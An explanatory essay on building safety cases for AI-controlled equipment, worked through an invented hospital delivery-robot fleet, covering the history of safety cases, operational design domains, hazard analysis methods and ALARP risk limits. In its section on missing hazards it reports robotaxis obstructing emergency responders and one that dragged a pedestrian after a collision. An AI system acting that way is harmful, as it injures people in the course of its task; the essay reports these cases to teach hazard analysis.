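# Safety cases and risk communication for AI that controls physical equipment

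## What a safety case is, and what changes when AI controls the equipment

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Operators of nuclear reactors, oil platforms and railways write safety cases, and regulators or independent assessors check them for faults. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of AI policy that the White House's National Science and Technology Council published in October 2016, said AI practitioners could learn much from experience with "aircraft, power plants, bridges, and vehicles." These lessons covered verification and validation (checking that a system meets its specification, and that the specification suits the job), building a safety case, managing risk, and communicating with stakeholders about risk.

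The advice grew out of a worry about AI that controls physical equipment. Such a system has to move from the "closed world" of the laboratory to an "open world", where it will meet objects and situations that its designers didn't anticipate. Experts at the workshops behind the survey named safety and control as one of the main barriers to real-world use, and the officials recommended that AI and safety professionals work together towards a mature field of AI safety engineering. Nine years later, the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) still reported minimal interaction between the two communities.

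AI-controlled equipment is already in service. Robotaxis carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, mobile robots share corridors and warehouse aisles with people, and some plant operators let learned software adjust industrial processes. The example used throughout is an invented hospital that wants to run twenty delivery robots, carrying medicines, meals and linen between the stores and the wards along corridors full of patients, visitors and staff. Somebody has to decide whether that is safe enough, and on what grounds. All figures in the example are assumed.

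### Claim, argument and evidence

The definition above derives from a British defence standard, which also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), by the computer scientist John Rushby, divides a safety case into three parts. The claim states the property to be shown. The evidence consists of the tests, analyses and records relevant to it. The argument explains why that evidence is enough to establish the claim.

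A safety case for a lift might claim that the car cannot move while a landing door is open. The evidence might be a wiring diagram in which the motor's safety circuit runs through a switch on every door, and a log showing that the car never moved when a technician tried to start it 200 times (an assumed figure) with a door open. Neither establishes the claim alone, so an argument has to connect them. The motor needs current through every switch, an open door pulls its switch apart, and the log shows that the installed switches behave as drawn.

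Once somebody has written this down, a reader can challenge it. The reader might object that the contacts could weld together, and the designer might reply that the door forces them apart mechanically. The reader might also object that a maintenance worker could bridge a switch with a wire to run the car with the doors open, then forget to remove the wire. Nothing in the diagram or the log rules that out, so the case needs more evidence, such as evidence that the controller detects the bridge and keeps the lift out of normal service.

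Real safety cases contain hundreds of such steps, each supported by evidence or by smaller claims, and practitioners often draw them as diagrams. Rushby stresses that the steps are inductive, meaning that they give strong reasons but not proof. They also depend on assumptions that nobody demonstrates. Holloway gives the most common example in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, a NASA paper on aviation software. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, and an argument that engineers have eliminated every identified hazard assumes that they identified every credible one.

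### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

British regulators began to require safety cases after a reactor fire in 1957, when one of the plutonium production piles at Windscale, in north-west England, ignited and burned for several hours. Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act in 1959 and revised it in 1965. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of practice in six British industries, traces the requirement to the licensing scheme in that legislation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to 1965. The new law did not cover Windscale at first, because the inspectorate's remit was limited to civil power production.

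The practice of arguing that a plant is safe before building it came later, and for commercial reasons. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* traces this practice to the early 1970s, when an inspector disliked the boiler design for a reactor under construction at Hartlepool and the inspectorate stopped the work. Redesign and modification took nearly 18 months, at great cost to the national electricity utility. The utility did not want inspectors demanding changes to half-built stations again, and that concern led to the preliminary safety report, which the regulator sees before construction starts.

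The offshore oil industry adopted the idea after a much worse accident. On 6 July 1988, an explosion in the gas compression module of Piper Alpha, a North Sea production platform, started a series of fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. The government appointed a judge, Lord Cullen, to hold a public inquiry, and the energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented the findings to the House of Commons in November 1990 (Hansard, 1990). Cullen blamed the underlying causes on failures of communication and weaknesses in management control. Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found deficiencies, and the operator, Occidental, had even been successfully prosecuted. But the inspectors had not examined closely enough how the company managed safety.

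*Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) describes the old system as a set of rigid regulations that applied equally to every installation and that inspectors enforced. An inspector checking against rules can find a missing fire extinguisher more easily than a company whose managers are too easily satisfied. The principal one of Cullen's 106 recommendations therefore made the operator responsible for assessing the whole installation and presenting the result to the regulator as a safety case. No new platform would start up until the regulator had accepted its case. Most new regulations would set goals and let operators choose how to meet them, though Cullen expected to keep some detailed rules. He also wanted operators to update the case at regular intervals and after any significant change (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990).

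Regulations followed in 1992, and after 30 November 1995 it was unlawful to operate an installation in British waters without an accepted safety case. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that by March 1995 the regulator's assessors had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before acceptance and 575 more that might have prevented it. Compliance had cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. On thirteen installations with usable figures, expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19 once planned improvements were counted.

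That last result deserves some caution because the numbers came from risk calculations in the operators' own safety cases and included work still to be done, and three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the fall. The regulator doubted that the regulations alone were responsible. In its survey of 1,102 offshore workers, more than one in five wrongly thought that the regulator wrote the safety cases.

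Other British industries also adopted safety cases, usually after accidents of their own. Railways got their regulations in 1994, after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham rail crash and during privatisation. Defence procurement followed in 1996. These industries adopted the method because writing the reasoning down seems plainly better than leaving it in people's heads, which is a respectable reason, but they had not measured whether it worked. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation through safety cases works better than regulation without them, and the inquiry into the loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft severely criticised how its safety case was written and assessed. The record of safety cases is therefore weak support for recommending them for AI.

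Developers of general-purpose AI models now use safety cases too. Feakins and colleagues cite the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and a research programme at the UK AI Security Institute.

### Who has to show what

In British nuclear power and offshore oil, the operator must argue that its operations are safe. The standard licence conditions of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) require an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, along with arrangements to review it periodically. Operators can choose their own methods and adopt new ones without waiting for a rule to change, but the regulator then needs people able to judge an argument it has never seen before. One American scholar cited by Sujan and colleagues opposed bringing the British regime to the US petrochemical industry because the US regulator lacked the resources to do this.

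Civil aircraft are regulated differently. The maker satisfies detailed requirements and follows an agreed process, and an authority checks that it has done so. The central document for software is DO-178C, whose 71 objectives all apply to the most critical programs. They cover, for example, whether the finished code complies with its requirements and whether the tests have exercised every statement in it. A developer does not have to explain why meeting the objectives makes an aeroplane safe, and Holloway found little or no rationale in DO-178C itself. Holloway set out to reconstruct one in a project whose final report the FAA, the American aviation regulator, later published. In an early sorting, only 21 of the 71 objectives bore directly on whether the software was correct, while 36 raised confidence in that conclusion and 14 supplied context.

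American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards in areas such as braking, lighting and crash protection. The government doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale, but it can test cars afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. Self-certification suits properties that a test can measure, such as stopping distance, but it gives the public no explanation before the sale of why the vehicle as a whole is safe.

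People who write about AI often blur these differences. For instance, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes safety cases as common in aviation and nuclear power. Parts of aviation do use them, including European air traffic services and British military aircraft. But civil aircraft certification does not require one, as Sujan and colleagues point out, and this is the part of aviation known for its safety record. The National Academies put the fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, someone who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

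Aviation shows that safety cases are unnecessary only for products that resemble their predecessors. Rushby wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to faulty software, though some had come from faulty requirements, which DO-178C does not cover. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 also involved faulty requirements. The flight-control software worked as specified, but the specification let one bad sensor push the nose down. Rules based on experience with earlier machines give less assurance as new machines differ more from them. A hospital robot steered by a neural network has few predecessors, and it has no counterpart to DO-178C's 71 objectives with decades of service behind it. Its maker therefore has to supply the reasoning that an aircraft supplier can leave implicit.

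### What the older methods assumed

Writing a safety case for such a robot is harder than writing one for a lift, because the established methods rely on assumptions about how a system is designed and used. Normally, engineers write requirements, break them down into requirements for each part, build the parts, and test at every level against those requirements. They look for hazards by working backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it (fault tree analysis) or forwards from the failure of each part to its effects (failure mode and effects analysis). Trained people then run the finished system in the conditions it was designed for. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the case stays largely the same once the design has passed, until somebody changes it.

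Suppose the lift maker replaces the door switch with a camera and a neural network that recognises people in the doorway. The network is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

When AI controls the equipment, the first thing a safety case loses is the written requirement. Nobody can break "detect every person in the doorway" down into statements about pixels that a programmer could implement and a tester could check, so developers use thousands of example pictures instead. The National Academies explain that it is difficult even to define whether the examples cover enough, because each image contains so many values that every new one lies far from all the others. In the hospital, the examples may include plenty of people walking but hardly anyone lying on the floor under a blanket, even though the robot most needs to detect that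 person.

When AI controls the equipment, engineers also lose a full understanding of how it can fail. A switch can stick open or closed, and an engineer can design for both. A neural network can be wrong when nothing has broken, and engineers cannot yet interpret its parameters well enough to find its weaknesses by inspection. Small changes to a picture, invisible to a person, led one well-known network to label a school bus an ostrich. The National Academies compare an error rate of 5 per cent, which they call excellent on a standard image-recognition test, with the failure rates below one in a billion that designers expect of critical subsystems. They judge the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone.

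The comparison is rough because the one-in-twenty figure counts errors per picture, while targets such as one in a billion normally count failures per hour. A robot takes many pictures of the same person as it approaches. The next picture would correct most mistakes if they occurred at random, but extra pictures don't help if the network misses the person under the blanket every time. Still, no plausible adjustment turns one in twenty into one in a billion, so the rest of the robot has to be safe when the network is wrong.

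Developers can partly restore the stable design that a classical safety case assumes. Lee and colleagues say that classical cases depend on predictability, with the same inputs always producing the same outputs. A network whose maker has frozen it can usually meet that condition, but there is no guarantee that similar inputs will produce similar outputs, so a successful test in one corridor is limited evidence of how a robot will behave in the next. Retraining also changes the frozen behaviour, and a new version that handles wheelchairs better may handle crutches worse. Lee and colleagues also warn that some applications run on models which an outside supplier can update without notice. Their concern is mainly with generative AI, so it applies to a robot that takes spoken orders through another company's language model but not to one that carries its own fixed vision network.

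The people around the equipment may also be untrained. Pilots and reactor operators train for years, and Cullen criticized Occidental for not adequately preparing workers on Piper Alpha for a major emergency. The hospital can train its porters and nurses, but not a confused patient or a visitor's child who jumps in front of the robot to make it stop. The same is largely true of people on a street, and in a home the only operator may be the person the robot could hurt.

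The White House officials were addressing the assumption of a bounded environment in 2016 when they quoted an example from AI researchers, in which a cleaning robot that learns its habits on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office. Ideally, a robot would notice anything new and slow down or keep its distance, but existing methods have difficulty telling whether training has covered a given input. Engineers can restore some of the boundary by defining an operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and kinds of people the system is meant to work with, and keeping the machine within it. The hospital might exclude the emergency department and the children's ward. This helps only if the robot, or someone watching it, can tell when the conditions no longer hold, such as when an evacuation fills a permitted corridor with beds.

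How much of the traditional safety case method still applies depends heavily on the setting. A learned controller for a chemical process has no complete written specification or list of failure modes, but it operates behind a fence, among trained staff, and engineers already know the safe limits for the temperatures and pressures it controls. A relief valve will open at its set pressure whatever the network does. A hospital robot has no fence. Its nearest equivalent to a relief valve is stopping, which can itself be dangerous if the robot stops across a fire door.

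## Describing the system, its surroundings and its hazards

The writers of a safety case have to settle what the system is, where it will work and what could go wrong before they can argue anything. In the hospital example, the managers now plan to use fifty delivery robots instead of twenty. Each robot weighs 120 kg when loaded, has a top speed of 1.5 m/s and steers by learned vision and planning. It will run for 4,000 hours a year, or 200,000 robot-hours a year for the fleet. All these figures are assumed. At top speed, a loaded robot has 135 joules of kinetic energy, nearly twice as much as an adult walking briskly, and many of the people around it are frail.

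### Where the system ends

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, recommend drawing the system boundary around everything over which the designers have some control. This is wider than the boundary a robot maker would naturally draw, which is around the robot. The engineers of a nuclear plant, for example, can control a release of radioactive material but not the wind that would carry it towards a town, so the release is part of the system and the wind is part of its environment.

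By that rule, the hospital's system includes the remote staff who take over a stuck robot, the technicians who clean and refit its cameras, the map, the wireless network, and the lifts and doors that the robots operate. Any of these can create a hazard even when the robot itself works perfectly. For example, a technician may refit a camera so that it points slightly too high and misses the floor just ahead, or the map may still show a corridor that builders have closed. ISO 21448, the standard on harm that road vehicles can cause without having a fault, has a similarly wide scope, which includes remote operators, maps, and back-office messages that can affect a vehicle's decisions (ISO, 2022).

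The network matters because of what the machine does when the connection drops. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) considers a remotely driven vehicle that brakes suddenly whenever it loses its connection. The vehicle is behaving as specified, but the driver behind may run into it, and in a simulation the probability of such a crash was too high to neglect. The paper treats a fallback that cannot cope with foreseeable traffic as a flaw in the specification. A hospital robot that halts whenever the Wi-Fi fails has the same flaw if it can halt in a lift doorway.

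Bystanders are harder to place inside or outside the system boundary. The hospital cannot control what visitors do, but it chooses where they meet robots and which lights or sounds warn them. A workable description puts those arrangements inside the boundary and records visitors' likely behaviour as assumptions, such as that some will step in front of a robot, lean on it or leave a wheelchair in its way.

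A sound design can fail if its surroundings are described too vaguely. Leveson and Thomas describe rental cars in Washington state with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device worked, but when people took the cars on ferries, the ferries' motion triggered it. One day the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks.

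### An operational design domain that somebody can test

The operational design domain (ODD) describes the system's surroundings, and the car industry already has headings for it. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains that ASAM, a standards body for vehicle development, sorts the conditions into scenery, environment (such as weather and lighting) and dynamic objects (such as vehicles and pedestrians). The draft UN regulation on automated driving would have manufacturers describe much the same things, plus geographic limits, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

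An ODD organised under headings still needs measurable limits to be testable. If the hospital's ODD says "well-lit main corridors", a tester can't tell whether a dim passage at six in the morning counts. The robot also needs a way to detect when it has crossed a limit.

| Condition | Vague wording | Testable wording (assumed) | How the robot can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Main corridors | Mapped corridors at least 2.4 m wide, outside the emergency department and children's ward | Position on the map |
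| Light | Well lit | 100 to 1,000 lux at floor level | Light meter |
| Floor | Level and dry | Slope of at most 1 in 20, no standing water | Tilt sensor for slope; staff reports for water |
| People | Not too busy | At most ten people within 5 m | Count from the learned vision |
| Building | Normal operation | No fire alarm or evacuation | Signal from the alarm panel |

With limits like these, a tester can dim a corridor to 100 lux, check that the robot still finds people, then dim the corridor further and check that the robot withdraws.

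Even a carefully written ODD won't list everything that can happen inside it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) treats listing every driving situation as impossible and instead requires tests to cover all the essential scenarios in the design. A hospital corridor is smaller than a road network, but the situations in it are no easier to list. Sooner or later it will contain a helium balloon, a guide dog or a porter dragging a mattress. The hospital also can't dismiss a situation because it is rare, because an event that one robot would meet once in two and a half years will happen to the fleet twenty times a year.

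A person enforces the limits of most machines, as when a pilot declines to fly into a storm. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that an autonomous system must by default enforce its own limits. It should refuse a trip that would start outside the ODD, and it needs an acceptably safe response when events push it outside without warning. In the hospital, a fire alarm would push all fifty robots out of their ODD at once, wherever they were.

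The right-hand column of the table shows how far the robot can do this. It can check its position, the light level and the alarm signal without the vision network, but it needs the network to count people, and a crowd may itself cause the network to make errors. Writing "no people lying on the floor" into the ODD would be useless, because the robot could stay within that limit only by recognising a person on the floor, which it may fail to do.

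*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which uses camera-guided aircraft landing as its test case, notes that the operational design domain (ODD) limits for a whole system don't always match the limits of the data behind its learned component. A freshly polished hospital floor may leave an accurate light reading within bounds while producing reflections unlike anything in the training pictures. One approach the paper describes is to translate the ODD into required image characteristics and check the data against those.

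### Asking how functions deviate and how parts fail

Analysts need to describe hazards as states of the whole system. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing causes such as "brake failure" as hazards, because this narrows the analysis from the start. The hazard "robot moves towards a person on the floor", for example, leaves open whether the cause is a worn brake, a wrong map or a misread image.

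In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, analysts start with what each function should do. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes how a team, usually of five or six people, looks for ways the system could deviate from its design. The team works through guide words such as "no", "more", "part of", "late" and "other than".

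Suppose the network's function is to report people and obstacles in the robot's path. With "no", the team considers a patient whom the network doesn't report. "More" suggests people who aren't there, such as reflections in a glass door, which make the robot stop unnecessarily. "Part of" might bring up the network reporting a patient but not the drip line trailing from their arm, and "other than" might bring up it reporting a patient under a blanket as a pile of linen. HAZOP works fairly well for misjudgement, since the team only needs to imagine a wrong result, not a broken part. But looking for deviations from the intention assumes that the intention was right. If the designers intended the robot to stop whenever it was unsure, a robot that stops across a fire exit hasn't deviated from that intention, and a team that follows the guide words mechanically may miss this hazard.

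In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects on the whole machine. They often score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to decide which failures to deal with first. The method suits the robot's brakes, motors, battery and radio because engineers know how such parts fail. It is weaker on combinations of failures because analysts normally follow one cause at a time.

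It is weaker still on the vision network. An analyst can enter "does not report a person" as a failure mode, but has no broken part to list as the cause and no failure rate to look up. In the worksheet that Sulaman and colleagues produced for a car's collision-avoidance system, for example, wrong detections by radar or camera are attributed to a software defect or a device failure, with no mention of a working detector that misreads a scene. The entry scored 18 out of a possible 125, and only one of the 21 entries scored lower. The stated effect was that the driver would receive no warning, which is tolerable if the driver is looking at the road, but a hospital robot has no driver.

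### STPA, worked on one command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson has developed since 2004, accounts for accidents in which parts interact badly even though none has failed. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an airliner whose software blocked reverse thrust in flight, as it should. When the aircraft landed on a very wet runway, its wheels slid over the water and the software did not get the usual signs of a landing. The software therefore kept blocking reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

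Analysts start by listing the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw the controllers, the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. In the hospital, remote staff direct the fleet software, which sends each robot on its errands. The robot's planner commands the wheels, and the cameras and other sensors supply feedback. For every command, such as the planner's "proceed" command to keep driving, the analysts ask when it would be hazardous to withhold it, to give it, to give it too early, too late or out of order, and to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

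The planner can create a hazard by withholding "proceed" when the robot is standing in a fire exit and the alarm has sounded. It can also create one by giving "proceed" while a patient is lying on the floor ahead, or while a drip line hangs across the robot's path between a patient and a stand, because the robot can catch the line and tear it out. After the robot has bumped into somebody, the planner could give "proceed" too early, before anyone has established where that person is.

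The "proceed" command can also last too long. Suppose braking starts half a second after the command ends, and the robot then slows by 1 m/s every second. From top speed it travels 0.75 m before it brakes and about 1.13 m while braking, nearly 1.9 m in all. If a person steps out from behind a trolley and the planner ends the command only when the person is 1.5 m away, the robot will hit the person at almost 0.9 m/s.

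Leveson and Thomas require each answer to name a context, since nobody would build in a command that was always unsafe. They also want the context to describe actual conditions, not what the controller believes them to be. The analyst therefore writes "gives 'proceed' while a patient lies in the path" and leaves out whether the network noticed the patient. This wording makes STPA useful for AI because it covers both a misjudgement and a broken camera. The analyst can then restate it as a requirement that the planner must not give "proceed" while a person lies in the path.

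| Hazard | Unsafe use of "proceed" | How it can arise with nothing broken | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot moves towards a patient on the floor | Given while the patient lies in the path | Network takes a blanketed patient for clear floor | Crushing, fractures |
| Robot moves into a trailing drip line | Given while the line crosses the path | Network detects patient and stand but not the thin tube between them | Bleeding, interrupted treatment |
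| Robot blocks a fire exit | Withheld during an evacuation | Planner stops when unsure, and the crowd leaves it no clear route | Delayed escape |
| Robot moves while a person is against or under it | Given too early after contact | Person is too close for the cameras to see | Dragging, crushing |
| Robot is too close to a walking person to stop | Continued too long | Person steps out from behind a trolley | A fall, a broken hip |

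Leveson and Thomas would probably group several of these rows, since they advise starting with no more than about seven to ten broad hazards and dividing them later. The hospital keeps the rows separate because a fix for one hazard, such as a sensor close to the floor, may have no effect on another.

The analysts then work out why each unsafe command might occur. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sorts the explanations into four classes, by whether the problem lies in the controller, the feedback it receives, the path that carries its command or the equipment it controls. If the vision network fails to detect a patient, the analysts can classify the failure as a feedback problem or a controller problem, depending on whether they treat the network as part of the sensing or part of the planner. Either choice is acceptable as long as the analysis covers the network.

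Leveson and Thomas describe STPA's four questions as provably complete, but this applies only to the ways a command can be unsafe, not to the contexts in which it is unsafe. So somebody still has to think of the drip line. STPA also doesn't produce probabilities, which the hospital will need when it sets targets for acceptable risk.

### When the AI has misjudged the scene

An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in road vehicles, on the assumption that a vehicle is safe if it works as intended. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault. These come from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits on what the system can do. An insufficiency may stay hidden until the vehicle meets a triggering condition, a feature of the scene that exposes it. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, gives the example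 of an emergency braking system that brakes because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead.

In the hospital, the triggering condition might be a patient lying under a pale blanket on a pale floor, and the insufficiency might be that the network was trained on too few such images. Together they make the network wrongly output "clear floor", so the planner keeps outputting "proceed" and the robot moves towards the patient. Whether harm follows depends partly on the rest of the scene, such as whether a nurse is near enough to stop the robot.

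Describing a misjudgement this way lets engineers list scenes likely to mislead the network, stage them and watch the result. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) turns conditions such as hidden objects, clutter and narrow passages into layouts for a simulator. A layout counts as a triggering condition if the system breaks a safety limit at any point in the run. When the system fails in a scene, developers can improve the component or restrict what the system does, according to the summary of the standard in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). For example, the hospital might keep robots off wards where patients often fall.

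The division between faults and insufficiencies can hide a hazard. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside. One team might test the robot with a cracked lens and another might test it in the steamy corridor outside the kitchens. Both might pass it, even though the two conditions together would blind the camera. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes the extra work of keeping two frameworks consistent. It also describes ISO 21448 as vague on how to derive a risk limit for a single component from the limit for the whole vehicle.

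Finding the triggering conditions is a more basic difficulty. Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, finds no mature method for doing so systematically. ISO 21448 therefore also requires developers to evaluate the risk from hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified, which depends more on testing and experience than on analysis. The standard formally applies only to road vehicles, so the hospital can use its reasoning but cannot rely on it for approval.

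### Which method finds more

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA cost much less than older methods and found all the causes they did, plus many more. They are promoting their own method, and comparisons by other researchers are less one-sided.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once, on three different systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. On average, STPA found 44 per cent of the software safety requirements identified by the three methods combined, FMEA 33 per cent and fault trees 23 per cent. But STPA was the slowest, taking 116 minutes against 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees. The groups submitted joint lists, so each average comes from three lists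 written by near-beginners. The percentages also exclude any requirements that all three methods missed.

Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on the same car collision-avoidance system, with a different author applying each. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, with 13 in common and 30 in total. STPA missed eight of the hazards that FMEA found, which contradicts the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do. FMEA missed nine that STPA found. The two analyses took about the same time. Because each method had only one analyst, the differences in results may be due to the analysts.

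*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021) compares four hazard analysis methods as applied to automatic emergency braking. It assesses how readily engineers could accept and use each one, and discusses combining them. None of the three studies involved a self-driving machine, so they are weak evidence about which method best finds the scenes that cause a neural network to make errors.

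According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the robotaxi company combines fault trees, FMEA and STPA with its own hazard analysis for the software that determines how its cars behave. Waymo values STPA for exposing dangerous interactions, whether they come from a failure or from a shortcoming in the intended function. The hospital would do well to combine methods too, using FMEA for the robot's hardware, STPA for its commands and HAZOP for the vision network's outputs. A different person should lead each analysis, since the small studies don't show whether hazards were missed because of the method or the analyst.

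### How a missing hazard comes to light

Some gaps in the hazard list show up during the analysis. Leveson and Thomas advise that if an unsafe command leads to none of the listed hazards, a hazard may be missing. A hospital team that had listed only collisions would notice the gap when it analyzed the case of the robot in the fire exit, because the robot harms people there without colliding with them.

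Other gaps appear when engineers move from simulation to hardware. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for capturing space debris, whose developers had written 20 requirements. Some of these appeared satisfactory in simulation, but experiments on a physical testbed exposed limits in the hardware.

The remaining gaps appear once a system is in service, as many robotaxi incidents show. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that tracked the front half of an articulated bus and drove into the back half, which it had ignored. Others stopped together in a San Francisco street when a concert elsewhere overloaded the mobile network. The city's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis getting in their way, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Nobody showed definitively that anyone was injured as a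 result. Often the car had stopped because it couldn't handle the situation, a response its designers had intended as safe.

The worst of these incidents began when another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her, stopped, lost track of her and then pulled over, dragging her underneath. The company tried to present this as an unforeseeable event. Koopman and Widen reply that a vehicle that has just hit someone should not move off until it has located that person. An analyst could have reached the same rule by asking when a "proceed" command would come too early, without foreseeing how the pedestrian got there.

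The hospital may learn of hazards from warning signs less serious than an accident. For example, remote staff may repeatedly have to free robots at the same corner, or porters may start propping open a door that the robots tend to block. If a nurse keeps having to push a robot away from a fire exit, that is a hazard, even if it is logged as a nuisance.

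## Deciding how safe is safe enough

The hospital's managers need a limit to decide which of the listed risks they may accept. They choose one serious injury per million robot-hours (assumed). The fleet runs for 200,000 hours a year, so this allows 0.2 serious injuries a year, or one every five years on average. The limit covers every serious injury involving a robot, even one to a child who jumped in front of it, because the managers want to prevent injuries no matter who is to blame.

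Somebody will ask why the limit is one per million hours rather than ten or a tenth. Regulators and engineers in other industries have had to defend similar numbers, and whether the hospital can use one of them depends on the reasoning behind it.

### Limits on the risk to one person

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) starts with the risk to each individual. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets an upper limit of a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. Above these limits, HSE rules out an activity whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Below 1 in a million a year, it treats the risk as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits, as long as whoever creates it keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

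The lower figure comes from a comparison with the risks of ordinary life. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's chance of dying from any cause is about 1 in 100 a year, so an extra risk of 1 in a million increases it by one part in ten thousand. The upper figures come from the debate over nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the public be told how regulators judge such risks, and HSE published the first version of its tolerability document in response in 1988.

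HSE concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite", because it derived them for the activities that are hardest to control. In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit for workers. A company that has only stayed under the limit has therefore shown little about how safe it is. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework.

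Suppose a nurse spends 500 hours a year near the hospital's robots. At the target rate, the nurse has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a serious injury each year. If we assume that 1 in 100 serious injuries is fatal, the chance of death is about 1 in 200,000 a year. That is five times the broadly acceptable level and 1/200 of the limit for workers, so ALARP applies.

This calculation spreads the risk evenly over the robots' working hours, but a robot can't injure anyone in an empty corridor. If robots are near people for only a quarter of their hours, all the injuries happen in that quarter, so the nurse's risk rises to 1 in 50,000.

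The calculation may also need to consider someone at greater risk than the nurse. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for inspectors of major hazards, focuses on the hypothetical people at greatest risk, who in a hospital are probably frail patients on long stays. Suppose a patient spends 200 hours near robots in a year, and 1 in 10 serious injuries to that patient would be fatal (both figures are assumed). With the same correction for empty corridors, the target that looked comfortable for the nurse gives this patient a 1 in 12,500 chance of death, only just inside the limit for the public. Other people nearby would share some of the risk, so the true figure may be lower.

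### Whether to buy another sensor

The Court of Appeal defined "reasonably practicable" in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. A mine owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could decline a precaution only if there was "a gross disproportion between them". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* illustrates this with two extremes. Spending £1 million to prevent five workers from bruising their knees would be grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

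Most decisions don't require this weighing, because HSE expects employers to follow established good practice. Little established practice exists for a hospital robot with learned vision, so the hospital must apply what there is and then compare the costs and benefits of any further measures. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* says an employer can't use such a comparison to avoid a statutory duty, justify an intolerable risk or excuse evidently poor engineering.

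The robot's maker offers an extra sensor near the floor for £20,000 across the fleet. At the target rate, the hospital expects two serious injuries over ten years, and the sensor is assumed to reduce that to one. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a death at £2,264,000 and of an injury that keeps someone off work for at least seven days at £45,600, in 2025 prices. If a serious injury has a 1 in 100 chance of being fatal, preventing one is worth about £67,800.

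The sensor costs less than a third of that, so the hospital should buy it. What counts as gross disproportion would matter only if the sensor cost more. For risks close to broadly acceptable, HSE's inspectors expect employers to spend at least as much as the benefit and possibly twice as much. For risks at the upper limit, they expect at least ten times as much. The hospital might have to pay up to about £136,000 based on the nurse's risk, but nearer £680,000 based on the frail patient's. It therefore has to decide whose risk it is considering before it can say what is too expensive.

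HSE recommends checking how much the answer depends on the assumptions. If the sensor prevented only a tenth of injuries, the benefit would fall to £13,600. The sensor would then cost about one and a half times its benefit, but the hospital should probably still buy it. If the robots were already ten times safer than the target, the sensor would cost three times its benefit. The nurse's risk, corrected for empty corridors, would be 1 in 500,000, which is close to broadly acceptable. The hospital would then have a decent argument, based on the nurse's risk, for not buying the sensor.

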